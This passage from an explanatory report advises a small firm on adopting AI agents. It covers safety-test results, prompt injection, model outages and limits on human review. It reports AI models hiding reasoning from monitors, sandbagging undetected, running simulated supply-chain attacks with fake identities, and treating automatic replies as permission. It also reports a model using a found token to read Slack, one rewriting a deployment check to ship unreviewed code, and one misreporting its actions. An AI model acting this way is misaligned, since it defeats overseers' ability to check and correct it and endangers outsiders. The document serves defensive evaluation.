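The most useful results for an ordinary company come from a test of office work. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often they did something harmful. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of standing instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval.

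| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions, so the contractor should check that his own harness includes such a policy. Astra depends on the policy far less, which is a good reason to switch. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures, so these rates don't describe normal work, but a rate of 4.3% still doesn't justify letting an agent pay invoices unsupervised.

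Protection also depends on how the customer connects. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a task that seems to exceed the user's instructions. The monitor does not cover Astra in the Chat Completions API. For some requests through the Responses API, it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. Because it works alongside the agent instead of approving each step, some harm may be done before it reacts.

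### How many attempts, and whose

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to redirect an agent that reads it. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. The security company Gray Swan, using a curated set of attacks, estimated that an attacker given 15 tries at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. Repetition explains part of the difference. If each try has a 0.21% chance of success and the tries are independent, at least one of 15 tries will succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). Harder attacks probably explain the rest. The 8.5% figure is more relevant for an agent that reads incoming mail, because a fraudster can email it repeatedly.

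A report of zero failures should also state how many tasks were run. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably possible after *n* tasks without a failure. OpenAI tested dots, an always-on agent built on Astra, on 151 tasks with misleading notifications and saw no misbehaviour, but the true failure rate on such tasks could still be 2%. Claiming a rate below one in a thousand would require about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

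In one large test, OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had another model look for serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking. That model flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600, so a company with 2,500 similar tasks a year might expect one or two flags. But the tools were simulated, an AI did the judging, and OpenAI considers the result a better guide to its internal risk than to its customers' risk.

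The outside testers had less time. Apollo had three days, and AISI could not finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra acting as an agent. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 real-world hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither model solved a challenge in the hardest group. So at release, the case for the Critical rating rested largely on OpenAI's own laboratory work.

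Stronger outside support came on 1 December from AISI, which had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberate way in. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that Astra took over the network in all 11 runs that finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI gave the models only the objective, and they worked out new techniques themselves, which is close to OpenAI's second condition for Critical.

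Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several important gaps in the test, including disabled safeguards, no human defenders, one standard Windows protection turned off, and a set-up error that let the models reach internal systems from the start. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version and that customers get one with stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about the product, but stricter safeguards do not protect a company if attackers get past them or wait for an open model of similar ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now wants organisations to deal with flaws in connected systems within hours. By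 that standard, the two-day patching deadline in the haulage company's new contract already looks slow, whether or not the company ever uses Astra.

### What got worse

Most of the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concern better behaviour or added protection, but one is that Astra's chain of thought has become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

OpenAI measures how well a model can control its written reasoning by giving it arbitrary rules, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the models to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer, so a person checking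 that text for signs of trouble would have learned nothing about how the model reached its answer.

Another experiment comes closer to a real danger. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some successful attacks, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

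Astra could also hide deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, the reasoning monitor caught under 11% of the questions it got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it would do the same unprompted, but the result makes low scores on tests of dangerous abilities harder to trust.

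Customers are less able than OpenAI to spot trouble because they generally see only a summary of the reasoning. AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. A company that relies on someone reading its agent's explanations could therefore switch to Astra and get a better-behaved agent but a weaker check on it. It should instead check what the agent did, using the record of changed files, payments and network connections.

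Astra also showed smaller declines. In the replayed coding tasks, it received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, which matters to anyone whose agent works where credentials are stored.

### The simulated supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people install. An agent in AISI's own tests tried this on a real project in July, and the institute later built a simulation based on recent cases. In it, the model was given a hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the tools and the outside world.

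Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

For AISI's tests, the card gives a different count, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures probably come from different set-ups or count different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The card also reports that when AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs, a thirtyfold drop. Most companies could quickly add such a sentence to their agent's instructions, though it didn't prevent all misbehaviour in AISI's tests.

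Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Companies that use AI agents should therefore treat silence or an automatic reply as a refusal, and enforce this in the software that carries out the agents' actions.

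A company can infer from this test that Astra, without its filters, will sometimes attack outsiders when a hard task gives it a reason to. But the test doesn't show that the product the company buys will do so in 29% of tasks, or even 1%, because that product has the filters on and a task like updating a delivery website seldom gives Astra the same reason to attack. It also doesn't show that the filters would stop every attempt, because AISI had turned them off.

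OpenAI's own test had the opposite result. OpenAI gave the models nearly impossible hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face attack and says it did not train Astra specifically to pass it, though it did penalise cheating in general. The results may conflict because Astra improved most on failures similar to those OpenAI already knew about. Either way, the description "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" holds for only some temptations.

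Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted the outside findings, although the card included them. The *Safety overview* also omits them, so a customer who read only the publicity would have missed them. The parts of a card that describe outside tests are often the best place to start, since the developer has less control over what the testers find.

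### When the model suspects a test

The reasoning of many models now includes remarks that someone may be testing them. Apollo found such remarks in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In the same tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the remarks about testing were so frequent and it had so little time for the tests.

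OpenAI checked whether suspicion could explain Astra's good results in the replayed coding tasks. Astra showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring about the suspicions the models wrote down, but Astra may have had others that it didn't write down, and it writes down less than its predecessor.

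A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make the test overstate or understate the danger. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes noticed that details were wrong. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding the limits set for them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake offers real systems little protection.

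An adopter has an advantage over the laboratories here because it can test a model on real past jobs, which look like ordinary work. It should avoid file names such as "safety_test" and keep checking the agent's actions after approving it for use.

### An admission gate

OpenAI revised the card three times in September. It corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in the set-up, and added a warning that a lack of failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. A company should therefore record the date of the version of the card it relied on.

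The Critical rating alone should not stop a company from using Astra. A company can reasonably argue for never using a more dangerous model than the job requires, and OpenAI sells a cheaper one, GPT-6 Sol, which it rates High. GPT-6 Sol can do less damage: in a test of breaking through software barriers, it defeated 1 of 22 targets, while Astra defeated 10. But when both models found a message board with planted instructions to misbehave, GPT-6 Sol carried them out in 11% of runs and Astra in none. That weakness matters for a coding agent that reads a lot of text by strangers, so the choice for such an agent is closer than it looks from the ratings.

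The gate proposed here separates what the contractor can learn from the card from what he has to find out himself.

| Matter | What the card can settle | What the contractor has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Version | the model's name, rating and known changes | that his agent really runs on that version |
| Safeguards | what OpenAI blocks, and which interfaces it monitors | how often legitimate jobs stop, and what state they leave behind |
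| Accuracy | almost nothing | how many past jobs the agent gets right |
| Staying within bounds | the kinds of overreach OpenAI has seen | whether they occur in his own harness |
| Checking | that written reasoning is a weaker guide than before | whether his reviewer finds planted faults without relying on it |

OpenAI's examples of overreach are a good basis for tests. While debugging, Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. It also rewrote a script that allowed only the main branch of the code onto the live system, so that it could publish unreviewed changes. To test for similar behavior, the contractor can leave a dummy password in a settings file, ask for a change that a publishing rule forbids, and leave the agent's requests for permission unanswered.

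He can probably manage sixty trial jobs. Even if the model overreaches in none of them, the 3/*n* rule means it could still overreach in up to 5% of jobs. Sixty jobs are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one, so however well the trial goes, he has to use permissions to limit the damage from rare faults.

Any of the following should block admission until someone fixes it:

- the card describes a different version, or the supplier can replace the model without notice;
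- the agent would use an interface that the supplier doesn't monitor, and the adopter has no monitoring of its own;
- the main protection against serious harm is a person reading the model's explanation;
- the agent oversteps its authority in the trial, and nobody can show what would stop it next time;
- the job requires the agent to do something irreversible without a person's approval.

If the agent uses the dummy password in two of the sixty jobs, the contractor moves the real passwords to a store that the agent cannot read, adds a rule that an unanswered request means no, and runs the jobs again. If the second trial is clean, he can let Astra work on the copy of the website, where a person still releases every change.

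## Models withdrawn, delayed or retired by their suppliers

If the contractor's trial of Astra goes well, the upkeep of the website will depend on a model that OpenAI can change, restrict or withdraw. Customers of the big developers faced several interruptions of this kind in 2026. Worries about safety or misuse contributed to most of them, though these were not always the developer's own worries. Customers got at most eleven weeks' notice, and sometimes none.

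### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a few trusted Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, both models were unavailable to all users.

Anthropic withdrew the models because of a US export-control order, not because it had changed its mind about them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

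That evening Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order. He got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's other models still worked. The company apologised but could not say when Fable 5 would return.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it may be right. Either way, a customer who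 had read all of Anthropic's safety documents could not have predicted the outage, because it began with another company's report and a government's reaction to it.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The order lasted 18 days, 12 of them working days for a Monday-to-Friday office, while McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days of suspension. The damage was limited because customers had had only three days to build on the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a "fragile truce", and a similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do far more harm.

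### What changed when it came back

Fable 5 returned with a new misuse classifier. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. Such caution by a developer interrupts its customers' work in small ways, without an announced outage.

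When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. If an agent is working overnight, there may be nobody to read the notification. A company that had approved only Fable 5 could therefore have some of its work done by a model it had never tested.

The price of Fable 5 also changed. Anthropic planned to include the model in its subscriptions only until 7 July, after which users would have to buy credits. It moved the date to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). A team with no budget for credits would lose access even though the model was still available. A scheduled retirement can have a similar effect if the supplier removes an old model from its chat application but keeps it in the API. A company should find out whether its work uses the chat application or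 the API.

### A cancelled model and a cancelled contract

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a developer's caution. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance persistence against staying within bounds.

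Anthropic's hold on releases in November likewise affected models that customers did not yet have. A hold like this doesn't stop systems that are already running, but it may stop plans that depend on the new model. If the contractor had promised the haulage company a lower rate from October because GPT-6.1 would need less supervision, he would have had to keep the promise without the model. He should base his prices on models he has already tested.

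The cancellation also shows why his trial must measure more than how many jobs the model finishes. GPT-6.1 might well have beaten the Astra already on sale on a test that scored only completion. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI would investigate the regression and keep working on the underlying model. A later version may therefore have the persistence without the faults.

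Cursor, a tool for writing code with AI, lost its supply of OpenAI models after a change of owner. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August, Shah and Kalia report. OpenAI announced on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it would wind down its contract with Cursor, with 12 November as the proposed last day, and would not supply Cursor with future models.

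OpenAI said it cancelled because Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It added that Astra made it more accountable for how customers used its models. But OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal makes access to models a competitive weapon. OpenAI may have had both motives. The developers who used its models through Cursor had broken no terms and could not have prevented the sale that let OpenAI cancel. Any company that gets its model through another company's product runs this risk, including the haulage company, which gets its coding agent through the contractor.

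| Interruption | Notice | Scope | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspended by US order | none | every user, in every country | other Claude models, then Fable 5 again after 19 days |
| Fable 5 due to leave subscriptions | 7 days, then extended to 12 | subscribers, but not the model itself | the same model, for extra payment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | a few days before the planned month | plans only, since the model was unreleased | GPT-6 Astra, already on sale |
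| OpenAI's contract with Cursor | 76 days for current models, none for future ones | developers using OpenAI models through Cursor | supported OpenAI models through the developer's own API account |

### What Gartner recommended

Three days after the Fable 5 order, the research and advisory firm Gartner published guidance for its clients. Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues (2026) wrote in *First Take* that most companies' contracts with AI suppliers did not account for a government suspending a model. They told clients to look for gaps in their clauses on model availability and in their force majeure clauses, which excuse a supplier when events beyond its control prevent delivery. The guidance concerns continuity more than safety, and it is a fair criticism of what suppliers were offering.

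A better contract would have done little for Fable 5's users in June, because no clause could have let Anthropic ignore a federal order and a refund would not have helped them finish that day's work. Contracts are more useful when the supplier has a choice, as OpenAI did with Cursor. OpenAI says it gave the longest notice the contract provided for, so the contract's wording largely determined how much notice developers got.

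Mesaglio and colleagues also advised companies to rank their AI uses by how critical they are, how much they do unsupervised, whether anyone can undo their mistakes, and how much they depend on one model. Companies should then choose a substitute for each use rather than rely on the supplier's automatic one. For some uses the right substitute is a person. In October Gartner gave technology chiefs similar but more general advice, to avoid rigid dependencies so that they could switch providers.

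Gartner, which sells advice on this subject, suggests that companies should normally spread work over several models, but that may be too expensive for a small company. The haulage company can check with figures it already has. Without the invoice agent, it would spend £40,000 a year on clerks' time, or £160 for each of 250 working days, so a 12-day outage would cost £1,920. If keeping a second model tested costs £600 a year (another invented figure), it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such an outage is above 600/1,920, or 31%. The company would do better to write down how to match invoices by hand and have the clerks practise, though this works only while it still employs clerks who know how.

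The coding agent is different, because the contractor has promised to patch the website within two days. He needs a substitute that works at short notice, either another model or doing the work himself.

### Preparing the switch

For a use that does need a second model, the preparation has four steps.

1. **Fix the version.** Suppliers often offer a general name, which always leads to their latest model of a given type, and a longer name for one particular version. The contractor should use the longer name and keep it in a single settings file, so that changing models means changing one line. He should also log which model answered each request, in case the supplier has redirected some of them.

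2. **Choose and test a second model.** Opus 4.8 was an adequate substitute in June because the order covered only two models. A model from the same supplier would not help if that supplier cancelled the contract. A second American supplier would solve that problem, but not a US order that barred foreigners from every American frontier model. An open-weight model on the contractor's own machine would survive all of these, at the price of being some months behind and needing its own filters.

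3. **Keep the materials outside the supplier's tools.** These include the prompts, the descriptions of the tools the agent may use, its permissions, and the past jobs with known right answers that make up the test set. If they exist only in the supplier's account, the contractor may lose the means of testing a replacement on the day he needs one. Prompts also need adjusting, because wording that one model follows reliably may confuse another, so he should store a working set for each.

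4. **Rehearse.** On a quiet afternoon, the contractor blocks the main model halfway through a job and times how long it takes to get the second one working. The agent's software should recognise the error, stop, and tell a person. It should not retry all night or pick whatever model happens to be available. He also checks what state the interrupted job left the website in.

The rehearsal should include switching back to the main model. Fable 5 came back with a different classifier, so a company that had moved its agents to Opus 4.8 needed to rerun its tests before moving them back. Mesaglio and colleagues also suggest watching for scams during an outage, such as emails that offer to restore access but install malware.

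### Fixed versions and safety updates

A company that stays on one version of a model keeps its test results valid but gives up later improvements. Astra did harm far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's office tests, so a contractor who stays on Sol because he has tested it keeps the worse agent. Newer versions are not always safer, though. GPT-6.1 got worse at staying within limits. OpenAI caught the fault before release, but a company that accepts every new version automatically relies on its supplier to catch the next one.

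Even when a customer fixes the model version, the supplier can change the classifiers around it at any time, as Anthropic did. Customers should not want to stop this, since the change may close a hole that attackers are using, but they can detect it. Suppose the contractor runs the same twenty harmless jobs every week and the supplier normally blocks one of them. If the blocks are independent, five or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in 400 weeks, so he can be fairly sure that something has changed, even if the model's name is the same.

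When a new version is released, a reasonable compromise is for the contractor to stay on the tested one but set a deadline, perhaps a month after the release, for testing the new one and either adopting it or writing down why not. A serious fault in the current version can't wait that long. If OpenAI announced that the contractor's version leaks passwords, he should cut the agent's access to passwords the same day and then test the replacement properly. Reducing permissions takes minutes and doesn't require a new model, so he can deal with the emergency without skipping the tests.

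### The same gate for the substitute

Companies should put a substitute model through the admission gate before they need it, under the same conditions as the main model. Otherwise, they may be tempted to lower their standards during an outage, when replacing the model feels especially urgent. In EY's survey, nearly half of the US AI leaders had bypassed their own governance for an urgent deployment.

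A backup deserves this much testing even if it will run for only a few days, because a single job can still do as much damage, and the staff will be busy and unfamiliar with how the substitute behaves. An older or cheaper model may also have weaknesses that the main one lacks. GPT-6 Sol is cheaper than Astra and comes from the same supplier, which makes it look like the natural backup, but in OpenAI's tests it sometimes followed planted instructions that Astra ignored. If the contractor had removed a filter on incoming text because Astra didn't seem to need it, switching to Sol would expose the website to anyone who could get a comment in front of the agent. Mesaglio and colleagues likewise advise security teams to restore any controls they had changed when they upgraded to Fable 5.

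The substitute does not need to do everything the main model does. If GPT-6 Sol fails the gate for reading text written by strangers but passes the one for working on the contractor's own files, he can approve it for those files alone and do the rest of the work himself until Astra returns.

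## A firm with twice as much code to review

Most of the controls in the earlier cases end with a person checking something. Two clerks release the haulage company's payments, and someone must release every change the coding agent makes to its website. If the agents produce twice as much, these people must either spend more time checking or check less carefully, even if the model behaves perfectly. The limit is the company's oversight capacity, the amount of AI work its people can check well enough to catch serious errors in time.

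### The company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging makes it part of the product, usually after a colleague has reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

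The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. AI caused only part of the increase. The main estimate, which compares each AI user with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. But reviewers have to deal with the whole increase.

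Pull requests across the company increased 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
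| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there are now 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99 (32% of 310), roughly nine times as many. By the same arithmetic, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were not doing less. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

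Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI, and below 30% for contributors who run fleets of agents. The gap between ordinary AI-assisted work and work done without AI disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

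### What a flat revert rate shows

The usual measures of quality hardly changed at the company that doubled its output. It merged 91% of pull requests before the increase and 85% after, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. An enthusiast could conclude that the human reviews it no longer did had been unnecessary.

The merge rate doesn't support that, because lenient reviewers also merge most of what they see. The revert rate is better evidence, because engineers would have undone a lot of code if the company had started shipping changes that broke things immediately. He and colleagues therefore treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also checked what engineers did in the week after merging AI-written code. The engineers opened more bug fixes than after other changes, but also more new features, by nearly the same margin, so they were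 probably just busier.

But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. Engineers also repair many faults with a new change, which doesn't count as a revert. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer were up 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. The revert rate also misses security holes that nobody has found, and code that works today but that nobody will understand well enough to change next year.

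Even if the failure rate stays the same, more changes mean more failures. If 2% of changes go badly wrong, a firm that goes from 200 changes a week to 418 will expose its customers to about eight failures a week instead of four.

### Counting the hours

A company can estimate the reviewing it needs with one line of arithmetic:

hours needed per week = items per week × share needing review × hours per review

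It then compares the result with the hours its reviewers really have, after meetings, holidays and their own work.

Suppose a team's reviewers have 120 hours a week and receive 200 changes, each of which takes half an hour to review. They need 100 hours, so they have 20 to spare. If the developers then produce 2.09 times as much, the reviewers receive 418 changes and need 209 hours, which is 89 more than they have. To review every change, they would have to cut each review from 30 minutes to about 17. If they kept to half an hour, they could review only 240 changes, or 57% of the total.

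The shortage may be worse than that, because AI-written changes tend to be longer. In He and colleagues' data, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If review time grew in proportion, each review would take about 52 minutes and the team would need 364 hours.

But most companies should not expect a doubling. He and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, because conditions at this company were close to ideal. It was young and keen on AI, did not cap spending on AI tools, and had a lot of new code. In code collections started since 2022, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance.

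A smaller gain can still overload the reviewers. The example team has enough hours to review up to 20% more changes. If its volume grew by 46%, it would have 292 changes to review and need 146 hours, 26 more than it has. If its volume grew by 12%, it would need 112 hours, which is within its limit. So a company with mostly old code may have no problem yet, and it can check this with its own figures before it buys anything.

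The formula counts hours, but a reviewer can spend half an hour on a change and still miss the fault. A second calculation covers that:

faults that get through = items × share with a serious fault × share of those faults that reviewers miss

If 5% of changes contain a serious fault and half-hour reviews miss one fault in five, a firm with 200 changes a week has ten serious faults and misses two. With 418 changes a week, it has about 21, and if 17-minute reviews miss two in five, more than eight get through. About twice as many changes therefore lead to about four times as many missed faults. All three rates are invented, and the miss rate for 17-minute reviews is the hardest to guess.

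### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

In the largest recent test resembling the work of supervising an agent, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, gave them a coding job with an AI agent, and partway through replaced one of the agent's permission requests with an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

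The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated check that it was making the default. Both are reasons to expect a careful engineer to do better on a live system. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. Some of the decline may be a selection effect, since people who approve everything quickly get through more requests and so account for more of the later ones.

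In experiments on other kinds of work, people also let many errors through. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* reports that across all the experiments, the 1,372 participants accepted 73.2% of faulty answers.

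Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors too, though they may do better at diagnosis than the public does at puzzles. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, compared doctors who got some deliberately wrong AI advice with doctors who got only correct advice. According to the newsletter writer Patel, the doctors with correct advice scored 84.9%, while the others scored 14 percentage points lower and their first-choice diagnoses were 18.3 points less accurate. Part of that gap comes from the loss of good advice, so it overstates the harm the bad advice did. Still, all the doctors had training in AI and could ignore its suggestions.

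Studies of experts doing their own jobs offer reasons for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine studies detected automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over contrary evidence, and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about. In studies where experts did realistic work in their own field, the bias was much weaker or absent. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI's responses, and a cardiologist overseeing the AI usually spotted them.

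Experience doesn't fully protect reviewers from trusting AI too much, though. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which led the radiologists to trust the later ones. Supervisors learn to trust an agent in the same way when it works well for six months.

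Incentives and effort both affect whether reviewers reject an AI's mistakes. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, half got a 20-cent bonus for each right answer and were told immediately whether they had it right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that these rewards raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found, across five experiments, that paying for accuracy made people rely less on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors if doing so took extra work. A company therefore gives reviewers a reason to approve if it measures them by how many items they clear, or if its review form takes one click to accept and five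 to reject.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

In records of real use, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless things like listing files. But when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, but people clearly do read plans and object to them.

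Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users may have learned when this is safe, or they may just have got used to it.

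*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Users' approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as the name of a script but not what the script would do. (A few reports involved both.)

These findings suggest asking people fewer and larger questions. The haulage company's contractor could approve the coding agent's plan in the morning, let it work undisturbed on the copy of the website, and examine the finished change before releasing it. He would make two decisions that day, with enough information for both, and the permissions on the copy would limit any damage the agent could do between them. Better displays also help. In a test in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026),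 12 people found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned record of its steps. The improvement was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, though the small sample makes that figure very uncertain.

### Letting AI check AI

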